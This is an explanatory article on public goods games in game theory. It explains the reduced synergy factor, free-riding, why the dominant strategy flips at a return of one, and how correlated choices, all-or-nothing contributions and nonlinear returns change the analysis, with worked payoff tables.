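# Public goods games: free-riding, the reduced synergy factor and the tragedy of the commons

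## What is a public goods game, and what does the reduced synergy factor measure?

A public goods game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Economists use the game to study how much people will voluntarily pay for shared benefits. Biologists and physicists use it to study how cooperation arises and survives in large populations.

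The reduced synergy factor is the multiplier divided by the number of players. It measures how much a player gets back from each unit they contribute, which determines whether a player who cares only about their own winnings should contribute.

### Public goods and free riders

Economists call a good public when nobody can practicably keep other people from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves as much for everyone else. Street lighting, a stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, has both properties. A lamp lights the pavement equally for residents who paid for it and those who did not, and one person's use of the light leaves no less for others. A theatre performance has only the second property, since the theatre can turn away anyone without a ticket.

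Paul Samuelson gave the idea its mathematical form in 1954, when he described goods whose use by one person means "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the textbook pairing of non-rivalry and non-excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1969. In a 1939 footnote, Musgrave had already described the problem with funding such goods by voluntary payment. When many people share the cost, any one of them can pay less without noticeably affecting the service, but if they all do so the service shrinks. An earlier writer had dismissed people who behaved this way as a "pathological" group. James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance only in 1964.

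In a public goods game, free-riding means taking a share of the pool without contributing to it. Strictly speaking, nobody is free-riding if nobody contributes, because there is no pool to share, although the same incentive has produced that result.

### The payoff

Let N be the number of players and r the synergy factor, the number by which the organiser multiplies the pool. Each player can contribute up to one unit, at a cost c = 1 for the full unit. Player i contributes an amount aᵢ between 0 and 1, and S is the sum of all the contributions, player i's own among them. The multiplied pool is then r × S, and each player's share of it is r × S / N. Writing r̂ ("r-hat") for the reduced synergy factor r/N, the payoff of player i is

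πᵢ = r̂ × S − aᵢ

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) use this form of the game in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. The first term, r̂ × S, is the public part, which every player receives in the same amount no matter how much they contributed. The second term, aᵢ, is the private part, the cost that player i alone bears.

Suppose four players contribute 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 in a game with r = 2, so that r̂ = 0.5. The pool holds 2.5, the organiser doubles it to 5, and each player receives 1.25. After subtracting contributions, the payoffs are 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. In any round of such a game, a player who contributes less than another earns more, because they receive equal shares and differ only in what they contributed.

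Now suppose that one player adds a full unit to the pool. The group gives up one unit and receives r, so it gains r − 1. The contributor gets back only r̂, and the other N − 1 players each receive r̂ without giving up anything. So r̂ measures whether a contribution benefits the person who makes it, while r measures whether it benefits the group. A self-interested player's best choice therefore changes when r̂ passes 1. Researchers call this version the *linear* public goods game because r̂ is the same for every unit in the pool.

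The distinction between r and r̂ matters most when groups differ in size. With r = 2, a contributed unit becomes two units in a group of any size, but the contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four, 0.2 in a group of ten and 0.02 in a group of a hundred. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, varied group size and individual return separately to test whether large groups contribute less because they are large or because each member's return is small. A contributor got back 0.30 per unit in some of their groups of 4 and only 0.03 in some of their groups of 40, although the multiplier was 1.2 in both cases. To keep the return at 0.30 in a group of 100, they needed a multiplier of 30.

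Their design also affects how well the game represents a public good. If r stays fixed while the group grows, each newcomer reduces what everyone else gets from a given contribution, as an extra bather leaves less room on a crowded beach. If r̂ stays fixed, newcomers take nothing from anyone, so the pool behaves like a public good in Samuelson's sense.

### Four players, all or nothing

In the simplest version, each player either contributes the full unit (*cooperating*) or contributes nothing (*defecting*). With four players, c = 1 and r = 2, a player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many of the other three contribute.

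| Other players who contribute | Payoff of a free-rider | Payoff of a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

In every row the contributor earns 0.5 less than the defector, because they put in one unit and get back only 0.5. Defecting is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it earns a player more than any other choice, whatever the other players do.

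If all four players contribute nothing, each earns 0. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Here, a player who switched to contributing would drop from 0 to −0.5. If all four contribute, the pool of 4 becomes 8 and each player receives 2, for a payoff of 1. Everyone prefers this to the equilibrium, but it is unstable because any player can raise their payoff from 1 to 1.5 by contributing nothing.

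A game with this structure is a *social dilemma*. Robyn Dawes's *Social Dilemmas* (1980) defines one as a game in which each individual earns more by defecting, no matter what the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The linear public goods game meets both conditions when the multiplier r lies between 1 and N, or equivalently when r̂ lies between 1/N and 1. When r is below 1, defecting still earns each player more, but there is no dilemma, because the pool pays out less than the players put in and the group does best if nobody contributes.

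The definition concerns payoffs in money or some other external reward. Dawes distinguished these payoffs from what people value, which may include a clear conscience or the welfare of the other players. Someone who cares enough about such things may find the choice easy even when the payoffs form a dilemma, and may contribute without making a mistake.

In the laboratory, experimenters usually begin by giving each player a sum of money, the *endowment*. Isaac and colleagues handed out tokens at the start of each of ten rounds. A token in a player's private account earned that player one cent. A token in the group account earned money that the whole group shared. Economists call this design the *voluntary contribution mechanism*. With an endowment e, the payoff becomes

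πᵢ = e − aᵢ + r̂ × S

The endowment adds the same amount to every cell of the table. With e = 1, the free-rider's payoffs are 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the contributor's are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The gap in each row is still 0.5, so the equilibrium does not change, but a lone contributor no longer ends the game in debt. In theory, repeating the game for a known number of rounds does not help the group either. Self-interested players will give nothing in the last round, so they have no reason to build up goodwill in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

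A game can have this structure without a visible pool. In the "give some" game that Dawes described, each of five players either keeps $8 or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Each player ends up with $8 if all keep and $12 if all give. In a public goods game, a player who contributes c loses c − r̂c after getting a share back, and raises every other player's earnings by r̂c. These amounts equal the $8 a giver gives up and the $3 each other player receives when c is $11 and r̂ is 3/11, or about 0.27. The multiplier is then about 1.36, within the range from 1 to 5 that makes a five-player game a dilemma.

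### The two-player case

With N = 2 and r between 1 and 2, the public goods game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the best-known social dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects questioned separately by a prosecutor. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get lighter sentences if neither confesses than if both do.

The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S′ for cooperating with a defector. (The last is usually written S, but here S is the sum of contributions.) The game requires T > R > P ≥ S′. In the two-player public goods game, T is r/2, R is r − 1, P is 0 and S′ is r/2 − 1. With r = 1.5, the payoffs are 0.75, 0.5, 0 and −0.25, which meet this condition. If r is above 2, R is greater than T, so a player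 no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator. If r is below 1, R is less than P, so the players have nothing to gain from cooperating.

*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that one linear game among N players is equivalent to each player meeting each of the N − 1 others in a separate two-player game, provided that the population has no structure restricting who meets whom. In the four-player example, a contributor gives 0.5 to each of three partners at a net personal cost of 0.5, or one sixth per partner. Someone who contributes alongside two other contributors receives 1 from them and pays 0.5, for a net payoff of 0.5, as in the table.

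The arithmetic of a two-person game carries over to larger groups better than the behaviour does. Dawes pointed out that in a two-person game all the harm from defecting falls on one other person, who knows who caused it and can defect in return if the pair plays again. In a larger group the harm is spread across many people, the defector may stay anonymous, and withholding a contribution to punish one member also hurts the rest. Dawes therefore left two-person experiments out of his review of how people behave in social dilemmas.

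### One quantity, several names

The term "reduced synergy factor" is used in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through populations, and in the statistical physics that builds on it. "Synergy" refers to the growth of money in the pool. "Reduced" is physicists' term for a quantity divided by a natural scale of the system, here the size of the group. Dividing by group size makes groups of different sizes comparable. *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* (Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues, 2021) uses the reduced synergy factor to plot simulated groups of two, three, four and five players on a single scale.

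Experimental economists call the reduced synergy factor, r̂, the *marginal per capita return*, or MPCR. Isaac and colleagues define it as an individual's benefit-to-cost ratio for moving one token from the private account to the group account. If a token earns its owner two cents in the private account but earns each member one cent in the group account, the MPCR is 0.5. In the linear game, with the private return set to one, the MPCR equals r̂.

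Papers use different symbols for largely the same quantities. In physics, *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2011) uses r for the multiplier and calls it the "enhancement factor" and "multiplication factor". Among the behavioural studies, *Reciprocity or community* (2021) uses g for the multiplier, although Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues use g for group size. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) has no symbol for the multiplier and works directly with the return, m.

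| Work | Multiplier | Group size | Return to the contributor per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | r | n | r̂, "reduced synergy factor" |
| Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues | R | g | r, "reduced synergy factor" |
| *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game* | r | G | r/G, no separate name |
| *Reciprocity or community* | g | n | g/n, "marginal per capita return" |
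| *The dual-process approach to human sociality* | m × N | N | m, "marginal return for cooperation" |
| *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* | r, "marginal per capita return" | n | r/n, no separate name |

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because it uses the economists' name for the return to mean the multiplier. Readers can usually tell which is meant from the size of the number. In a social dilemma, the return to the contributor must be below 1 and the multiplier must be above 1, so a "marginal per capita return" of 3 must be a multiplier, and the reader has to divide it by the group size to get the return.

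## Why does the dominant strategy flip when the reduced synergy factor crosses one?

In the four-player game with r = 2, a player earned 0.5 more by withholding than by contributing, no matter how many others contributed. The difference was constant because a player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the others' contributions and one that depends only on the player's own.

Let B be the total that the other N − 1 players contribute. The pool then holds B + aᵢ, and the payoff of player i is

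πᵢ = r̂ × (B + aᵢ) − aᵢ = r̂ × B + (r̂ − 1) × aᵢ

The term r̂ × B is player i's share of what the others put in, which player i receives regardless of aᵢ. Player i controls only the term (r̂ − 1) × aᵢ. Contributing one more unit gives up 1 and returns r̂, so it changes player i's payoff by r̂ − 1. B does not appear in this term, so the change is the same however much the others give.

A player loses money on each cent contributed if r̂ is below 1 and gains money if r̂ is above 1. The loss or gain is the same for the first cent as for the last, so the best contribution is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, never an amount in between. The best choice therefore jumps from giving nothing at r̂ = 0.99 to giving everything at r̂ = 1.01, although a player who contributes the full unit loses or gains only a hundredth of a unit.

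Gokhale and Hauert (2016), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas*, make the same point in terms of cost. A contributor pays c and gets back rc/N from that contribution, so the net cost of contributing is c − rc/N, or 1 − r̂ when c = 1. In a group of four, the net cost is 0.5 when r = 2, zero when r = 4 and −0.5 when r = 6. The table gives the payoff from withholding, then the payoff from contributing.

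| Other players who contribute | r = 2 (r̂ = 0.5) | r = 4 (r̂ = 1) | r = 6 (r̂ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or −0.5 | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 or 0 | 1 or 1 | 1.5 or 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 0.5 | 2 or 2 | 3 or 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 or 1 | 3 or 3 | 4.5 or 5 |

When r = 4, a contributed unit becomes four, and each of the four players receives one. The contributor breaks even and the others gain 1 each. A self-interested player is therefore indifferent between contributing and keeping the unit, so every combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium. When r = 6, contributing earns a player 0.5 more than keeping the unit, whatever the others do. Contributing is now the dominant strategy, and if all four players contribute, each earns 5.

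Because B drops out of the comparison, a player does not have to predict what the others will do, or even believe that they are rational. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, contrast the public goods game with coordination games, in which people gain by matching those around them. There, news that a behaviour is spreading can lead more people to adopt it. In a linear public goods game with r̂ below 1, a player who learns that everyone else has contributed still does best by withholding.

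### Two thresholds, three ranges

Each contributed unit changes the group's total payoff by r − 1 and the contributor's own payoff by r̂ − 1. The group therefore gains when r exceeds 1, but the contributor gains only when r̂ exceeds 1, which happens when r exceeds N. Hintze and Adami (2012) derive both limits in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* and place the dilemma between them. They call r̂ the "re-scaled synergy parameter".

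| Multiplier | Reduced synergy factor | One unit's effect on the contributor | One unit's effect on the whole group | Dominant strategy | Best outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | below 1/N | loss | loss | withhold | nobody contributes |
| r between 1 and N | between 1/N and 1 | loss | gain | withhold | everybody contributes |
| r above N | above 1 | gain | gain | contribute | everybody contributes |

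When r is below 1, contributing costs the contributor more than it gives the other players. With four players and r = 0.8, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.2, for a net loss of 0.8, while the other three gain 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total. Self-interest and the group's interest therefore agree that nobody should contribute. They also agree when r is above N, but then everybody should contribute.

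When r̂ lies between 1/N and 1, where N is the number of players, individual and group interests conflict, and universal free-riding is the only equilibrium. Any player who contributes an amount a greater than zero could gain (1 − r̂) × a by contributing nothing instead, so no outcome with a positive contribution is an equilibrium. Universal free-riding is an equilibrium because a player who raised their contribution from zero to a would lose (1 − r̂) × a.

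Dawes calls this equilibrium *deficient* because every player does better when everyone contributes, getting r − 1 instead of 0. Universal contribution also gives the largest total payoff, since the payoffs add up to (r − 1) × S, which rises with every unit in the pool when r is above 1.

Contributors can come out ahead even when some players free-ride. When m players contribute, each of them earns r̂ × m − 1, which is positive once m exceeds 1/r̂. In the four-player game with r = 2, three contributors earn 0.5 each while the fourth player earns 1.5. Cooperation still collapses, because each contributor earns more by stopping. If one of the three stops, that player's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 and the other two fall to 0. If one of those two then stops, that player's payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, and the last contributor is left with −0.5 and does better by stopping too. Ye and colleagues note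 that if players keep switching to their best reply, the population ends in universal defection from any starting point, for every r between 1 and N.

### The gap inside a group

When r̂ exceeds 1, a player earns more by contributing than by withholding, but a contributor still earns less than any free-rider in the same group. Because their shares are equal, a free-rider earns exactly 1 more than a contributor, for any multiplier and any number of contributors. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* points out that this is true even if the multiplier varies with the number of contributors.

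Suppose that r = 6 and two of the four players contribute 1 each. The pool of 2 becomes 12 and everyone receives 3, so the free-riders earn 3 and the contributors 2. If one contributor now stops, the pool of 1 becomes 6 and everyone receives 1.5. The player who stopped has lost 0.5 but moved from joint last to joint first, because the other three players have each lost 1.5. Biologists call this spite, since the player accepts a loss in order to impose a larger one on everybody else.

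A free-rider earns 1 more than a contributor in the same group because both receive the same share of the pool, but only the contributor has given up a unit. A player who switches from free-riding to contributing adds a unit to the pool and gets r̂ of it back, so the switch has a net cost of 1 − r̂. Each row of the payoff table compares one player's two options for a given number of other contributors, so a free-rider and a contributor in the same group are on different rows. With r = 6 and two contributors in the group, a free-rider faces two contributors and earns 3, while a contributor faces only one other and earns 2.

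The flip at r̂ = 1 changes which choice earns a player more, but not how the choices affect their rank in the group. A player who mainly wants to finish ahead of the others does best by withholding at every value of r, which makes it harder to interpret laboratory games in which some players withhold even though r̂ is above 1.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) characterizes a linear social dilemma as one in which individuals who contribute more earn less, while groups that contribute more earn more. The paper uses regression to see how closely a more complicated game follows that pattern. The individual half of the pattern doesn't establish a dilemma by itself, because group members who contribute more earn less than the others even when r is above N and there is no dilemma. An analyst has to estimate how much each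 extra unit a person contributes would change that person's own earnings if the others' contributions stayed the same. In the linear game, that change is r̂ − 1.

Averages over many groups can mislead in the other direction. For example, there might be three groups of four with r = 2. In one group everybody contributes and earns 1, in another nobody contributes and all earn 0, and in the third two players contribute and earn 0 while two free-ride and earn 1. Free-riders do better in the only group that contains both types. Across all twelve players, though, the six contributors average 0.67 and the six free-riders 0.33. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because contributors are mostly grouped with other contributors.

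### Olson's argument about large groups

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) was the first book-length study of the free rider problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of its main claims is that the problem grows with group size, which David Hume had observed in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because the work is hard to organise and each looks for an excuse to leave it to the rest.

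In the linear game, enlarging the group can make free-riding the dominant strategy if r stays fixed, because r̂ = r/N then falls. With r = 6, a contributor gets back 1.2 per unit contributed in a group of five, exactly 1 in a group of six and 0.86 in a group of seven. A self-interested player therefore gives everything in the group of five and nothing in the group of seven.

Beyond that point, further growth raises the net cost of contributing, from 0.14 in the group of seven to 0.9 in a group of sixty, but a player who already gives nothing cannot give less. If giving declines gradually as groups grow, some players must be weighing other things against money. A wish to do one's part might outweigh a loss of 0.14 but not a loss of 0.9.

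If r̂ stays fixed instead, group size does not affect the dominant strategy, because N does not appear in r̂ − 1. With r̂ = 0.5, a contributor loses a net 0.5 whether the group has four members or a hundred, while the other members together gain 1.5 in the small group and 49.5 in the large one. The incentive to free-ride is therefore the same in both groups, but the larger group forgoes far more when its members do so.

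Whether r̂ falls as the group grows depends on the good. For goods like street lighting, r̂ stays the same as the town grows, so Olson's conclusion needs some support from outside the linear game, such as Hume's difficulty of organising a thousand people or the weaker social monitoring that the encyclopedia mentions. Where newcomers shrink everybody's return, the linear game alone is enough to support it. People seem to respond to this difference. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (2014) reports that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game with a constant return per unit, and less in a many-person prisoner's dilemma in which the benefit of full cooperation did not grow with the group.

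### What the proof assumes

The proof rests on four assumptions, and each of them can fail.

The flip at r̂ = 1 assumes that players care only about their own payoff. If a player instead values each unit that another player earns at w units of their own, contributing is worth r̂ − 1 + w × r̂ × (N − 1) to them. In the four-player game with r = 2, this is positive when w exceeds 1/3, so a player who values each other player's earnings more than a third as much as their own will contribute.

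The players must also play only once, so that nobody can reward or punish a choice later. Repeated play needs a separate analysis.

The flip at one requires linear returns, meaning that every unit in the pool brings back the same r̂. The encyclopedia's example of policing breaks this condition. Someone may be happy to let millions of others pay for a police force, yet join a local patrol if there were no police at all. The return on their effort depends on how many others already contribute, so their choice can't be predicted from a single value of r̂.

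Finally, the players must choose independently. The proof held B fixed when player i changed aᵢ. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, observe that the standard definition of a best reply implicitly assumes that a player's beliefs about everyone else do not change when the player considers switching strategies.

### When choices go together

Suppose player i thinks that each of the others will contribute with probability p if player i contributes, and with the lower probability p − q if player i withholds. Here q measures how much likelier another player is to contribute when player i does. The expected payoffs are:

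- from contributing: r̂ × (1 + (N − 1) × p) − 1
- from withholding: r̂ × (N − 1) × (p − q)

Subtracting one from the other leaves r̂ − 1 + r̂ × (N − 1) × q. Contributing therefore goes with the higher expected payoff when

q > (1 − r̂) / (r̂ × (N − 1))

In the four-player game with r = 2, the threshold for q is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. If each of the others contributes 60 per cent of the time when player i does and 20 per cent of the time otherwise, q is 0.4, and the expected payoff is 0.4 for contributing and 0.3 for withholding. If the figures are 50 and 25 per cent, q is 0.25, and withholding has the higher expected payoff, 0.375 against 0.25. The threshold of 1/3 is also the weight that a player had to put on the others' earnings in order to contribute, because both calculations count a fraction of what the player's unit is worth to the rest of the group.

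The threshold is close to 1 when r is just above 1, and falls to zero as r approaches N. As with Olson's claim, the effect of group size depends on whether r or r̂ is fixed. With r fixed at 2, the threshold rises from 1/3 in a group of four to 0.44 in a group of ten, and approaches 0.5 as the group grows. With r̂ fixed at 0.5, it falls from 1/3 in a group of four to 1/9 in a group of ten and 1/99 in a group of a hundred.

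One reason q might be positive is that players can sometimes tell what another player is about to do. Capraro and Halpern call players whose intentions can be detected in this way *translucent*. In their model, a player who intends to cooperate expects each of the others to cooperate with probability β, and believes that each would notice a change of mind with probability α and respond by defecting. Withholding then lowers each other player's chance of cooperating from β to β × (1 − α), so q equals α × β. An earlier version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (2014), finds that this player should cooperate in the public goods game if and only if α × β × r̂ × (N − 1) is at least 1 − r̂. In the four-player example, somebody who expects the others to cooperate 70 per cent of the time should contribute if they think the chance of being noticed is at least about 48 per cent.

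Capraro and Halpern offer this as an explanation of why people cooperate in anonymous experiments. They suggest that players bring a belief formed in face-to-face life, though they concede that it is arguably out of place in the laboratory. The evidence is indirect. For instance, liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. A player who contributes for this reason is still acting out of self-interest, but with a mistaken estimate of α.

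A more contentious reason for a positive q is that people who think alike will choose alike, even if they can't observe or influence each other. Hofstadter (1985) argues in *Metamagical Themas* that this should lead rational players to cooperate. For his *Scientific American* column in 1983, he asked twenty friends to choose once, without consulting anybody, between cooperating and defecting. Each friend's choice applied to a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. This is not a linear public goods game, since defecting gains $2 against a cooperator and only $1 against a defector, but it poses the same dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, yet everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and only $19 if all defected.

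Hofstadter compares the choice to an arithmetic problem. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without any contact, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. If reason alone also determines the right choice in the dilemma, every rational player will make the same choice, so either all cooperate or all defect. Each player does better if all cooperate, so each should cooperate. He calls players who reason this way, and who know that the others do too, *superrational*. In the public goods game, they have a q of 1, which is above the threshold whenever r exceeds 1.

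Hofstadter had hoped his friends would cooperate, but fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Some of the cooperators had reasons unlike his: one tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector. The result is evidence against the premise that intelligent people will reason identically, but it doesn't settle whether identical reasoners should cooperate. An ordinary player who expects 30 per cent of the others to cooperate if she defects would expect to earn more by cooperating only if she thought more than 73 per cent of them would cooperate if she did. Hofstadter accepts that players who regard their decisions as independent of everyone else's should defect.

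Causal decision theorists reject the inference even for perfectly similar players. They hold that people should judge an act by its effects, and that a choice does not cause the choices that merely correlate with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that one event can be a sign of another without influencing it, and that a good decision aims at good results instead of good signs. On this view, the calculation above is wrong to use p on one line and p − q on the other, because contributing may give player i evidence about B but does not make B any larger. With the same probability on both lines, q cancels and only r̂ − 1 remains.

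Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) gives the best-known form of the argument. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take or leave a visible $1,000, and also receives $1 million if a predictor foresaw that they would leave it. Lewis rewrites the prisoner's dilemma so that each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other prisoner leaves theirs. The other prisoner, as an imperfect copy of oneself, takes the place of the predictor.

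The copy can be very imperfect. If value is proportional to money, leaving the $1,000 has the higher evidential expected value when the two prisoners' chance of choosing alike exceeds 50.05 per cent. Lewis's measure of reliability equals (1 + q)/2, so his condition is the two-player version of the threshold for q. It is unusually easy to meet because of the sums in his story. In a two-player public goods game with r = 1.5, the players would have to choose alike more than two thirds of the time.

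Lewis grants that those who leave the thousand will probably get the million. He would still take the thousand, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million, and taking the thousand leaves him $1,000 richer either way. Hofstadter would reply that a player who changes their mind must also change their estimate of what the others have done. He imagines the others' answers already in sealed envelopes on the table. Someone who corrects a mistake in their own division concludes that they were wrong about the figures in the envelopes, not that the figures have changed.

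Both sides can accept the formula for q and the prediction that contributors will do better on average when q is high enough. They disagree about whether this is a reason to contribute. The payoffs can't settle that disagreement, which arises only when r̂ is below 1 and the link between choices is not causal. If other players would notice a withheld contribution and respond to it, a causal decision theorist counts that effect too. If r̂ is above 1, the threshold for q is negative, and both sides recommend contributing unless others are less likely to contribute when one contributes.

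## What changes when players can only give everything or nothing?

The all-or-nothing rule makes no difference to a self-interested player in the linear game, who already does best by giving either 0 or 1. Economists call this a *corner solution* because the best choice lies at the edge of the available range. The rule removes only the amounts in between, which such a player has no reason to prefer.

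Each player's payoff is linear in their own contribution, so giving half has the same average effect on everyone's payoff as giving everything half the time. In the four-player game with r = 2, a player who gives 0.5 loses 0.25. A player who tosses a coin and gives 1 on heads loses 0.5 half the time, an average loss of 0.25. Each of the other three players gains 0.25 on average in both cases. An all-or-nothing rule can therefore produce any average level of giving, although the result of a single round depends more on luck.

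### Drawing a game with two choices

When every player has the same two choices, a payoff depends only on the player's own choice and on how many players cooperate. Two curves then describe the whole game. Thomas Schelling and Henry Hamburger each analysed such games in 1973, and Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, combined their work. Let D(m) be the payoff of a defector when m players cooperate, and C(m) the payoff of a cooperator when m players cooperate, that player included. The game is a social dilemma if it meets two conditions:

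- D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1
- C(N) > D(0)

These conditions restate the two halves of the earlier definition of a social dilemma in terms of the curves. In the linear game, D(m) = r̂ × m and C(m) = r̂ × m − 1, so the first condition reduces to r̂ < 1 and the second to r > 1, which gives the familiar range.

The first condition compares each point on the D curve with the point on the C curve one step to its right, because a player who switches to cooperating adds one to the number of cooperators. Dawes warns against a common misreading, that the condition holds whenever the D curve lies above the C curve at every m. The D curve lies above the C curve at every m even in the four-player game with r = 6, where cooperating is dominant.

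In Dawes's example, three people each privately put a blue or red poker chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its owner $1. A red chip earns its owner $2 and costs each of the other two $1. If blue counts as cooperating, the defector's payoffs D(0), D(1) and D(2) are $0, $1 and $2, and the cooperator's payoffs C(1), C(2) and C(3) are −$1, $0 and $1. A defector earns $2 more than a cooperator in the same group, but a player gains only $1 by switching from blue to red. This is a linear public goods game with a cost of $2 and a reduced synergy factor r̂ of 0.5.

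The two conditions only loosely restrict the group's combined payoff between no cooperation and full cooperation. In another of Dawes's games, the combined payoff of four players is 8, 13, 15, 14 and 16 as the number of cooperators rises from none to four, so the third cooperator lowers it from 15 to 14. In a linear game with r above 1, by contrast, every contributor adds the same r − 1 to the group's total.

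### When each extra unit brings back less

An all-or-nothing rule starts to matter when returns are not linear. Suppose four players each have an endowment of 1, and each receives 1.6 × √S from a pool of S. The first units contributed then return much more than later ones.

If the players can give any amount, a small extra contribution returns 0.8/√S per unit to the person who makes it. The contributor breaks even when √S = 0.8, or S = 0.64. A player gains by adding to the pool when the total is below 0.64, and a contributor gains by cutting back when it is above, so any division of the 0.64 is an equilibrium. If the players split it evenly, each gives 0.16 and ends with 2.12, compared with 3.2 if everyone gave everything. Free-riding still lowers their payoffs a great deal, but it no longer empties the pool.

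Now suppose that the players must give 1 or nothing.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from keeping the unit | Payoff from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 3.77 | 3.2 |

A player gains by contributing only if nobody else contributes, so neither choice is dominant. In the equilibria where nobody randomises, exactly one player contributes. That player ends with 1.6 and the others with 2.6 each.

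There are four such equilibria, one for each possible contributor, and the payoffs do not determine which player it will be. If the players cannot agree on someone and all randomise in the same way, each contributes about 27 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of the time nobody contributes.

The all-or-nothing rule raised the equilibrium total from 0.64 to 1 in this case, but it can also lower the total. If each player receives 0.9 × √S instead, players who can give any amount contribute about 0.2 in total. Under the all-or-nothing rule, nobody contributes, because a lone contributor would give 1 and get back 0.9.

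The curve also means that giving half is no longer equivalent to giving everything half the time. With the original return of 1.6 × √S and nobody else contributing, a player who gives 0.5 ends with 1.63, while a player who tosses a coin to choose between giving everything and giving nothing averages 1.3.

### Synergy and discounting

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, describe curved returns in all-or-nothing games with one extra number, w. The first cooperator adds r̂ to every player's payoff, the second adds r̂ × w, the third r̂ × w², and so on. A player who joins k other cooperators therefore gets back r̂ × wᵏ for contributing 1. They call it *discounting* when w is below 1, so that each cooperator adds less than the one before, and *synergy* when w is above 1, so that each adds more. When w = 1, the game is linear. This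 w is separate from the synergy factor r.

Yeast is a biological example of discounting. Some yeast cells secrete an enzyme that turns their surroundings into food, which any nearby cell can eat. The first producer may save the group from starvation, while a further producer feeds cells that are already nearly full. Synergy can arise because doubling the enzyme concentration more than doubles the speed of some reactions.

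The return r̂ × wᵏ either rises or falls steadily with k, so it can cross the cost of 1 at most once. The type of game therefore depends only on whether the return is above or below 1 when nobody else cooperates (r̂) and when everybody else does (r̂ × w^(N − 1)). This gives four outcomes, shown here for groups of four.

| r̂ | w | Return from joining 0, 1, 2 or 3 others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
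| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 | defecting is dominant |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5, 1.05, 0.74, 0.51 | cooperators and defectors coexist |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5, 0.75, 1.13, 1.69 | two stable states: nobody cooperates or everybody does |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5, 1.35, 1.22, 1.09 | cooperating is dominant |

In the first row, synergy is too weak to help. Each cooperator adds a fifth more than the last, but even the fourth gets back only 0.86. In the second row, a player gains by joining one cooperator but not two, so a group settles with two cooperators and two defectors. In the third row, a player gains by cooperating only if at least two others do, so no player gains by switching alone when nobody cooperates or when everybody does.

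A player usually has to choose without knowing how many others will cooperate. Suppose that each of the other N − 1 players cooperates with probability x. Each of them multiplies the return by w with probability x and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so the expected return is

r̂ × (1 − x + w × x)^(N − 1)

Setting this equal to 1 gives the x at which a player is indifferent: 42 per cent in the second row and 52 per cent in the third. In the second row, cooperating earns more when x is below 42 per cent, so in a large population where better-earning choices spread, x moves towards 42 per cent from either side. In the third row, cooperating earns more when x is above 52 per cent, so x moves away from 52 per cent towards 0 or 100 per cent.

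Group size matters here even when r̂ stays fixed, because a larger group extends the list of returns. With r̂ = 1.5 and w = 0.7, cooperating is dominant in a pair, since the returns are 1.5 and 1.05, but a third player would get back only 0.74. With r̂ = 0.5 and w = 1.5, defecting is dominant in a pair, while in a group of three the last player to join gets back 1.13, so full cooperation becomes stable. (The text of Hauert and colleagues' paper gives the effect of group size under synergy the other way round, but the paper's own inequality leads to this result.)

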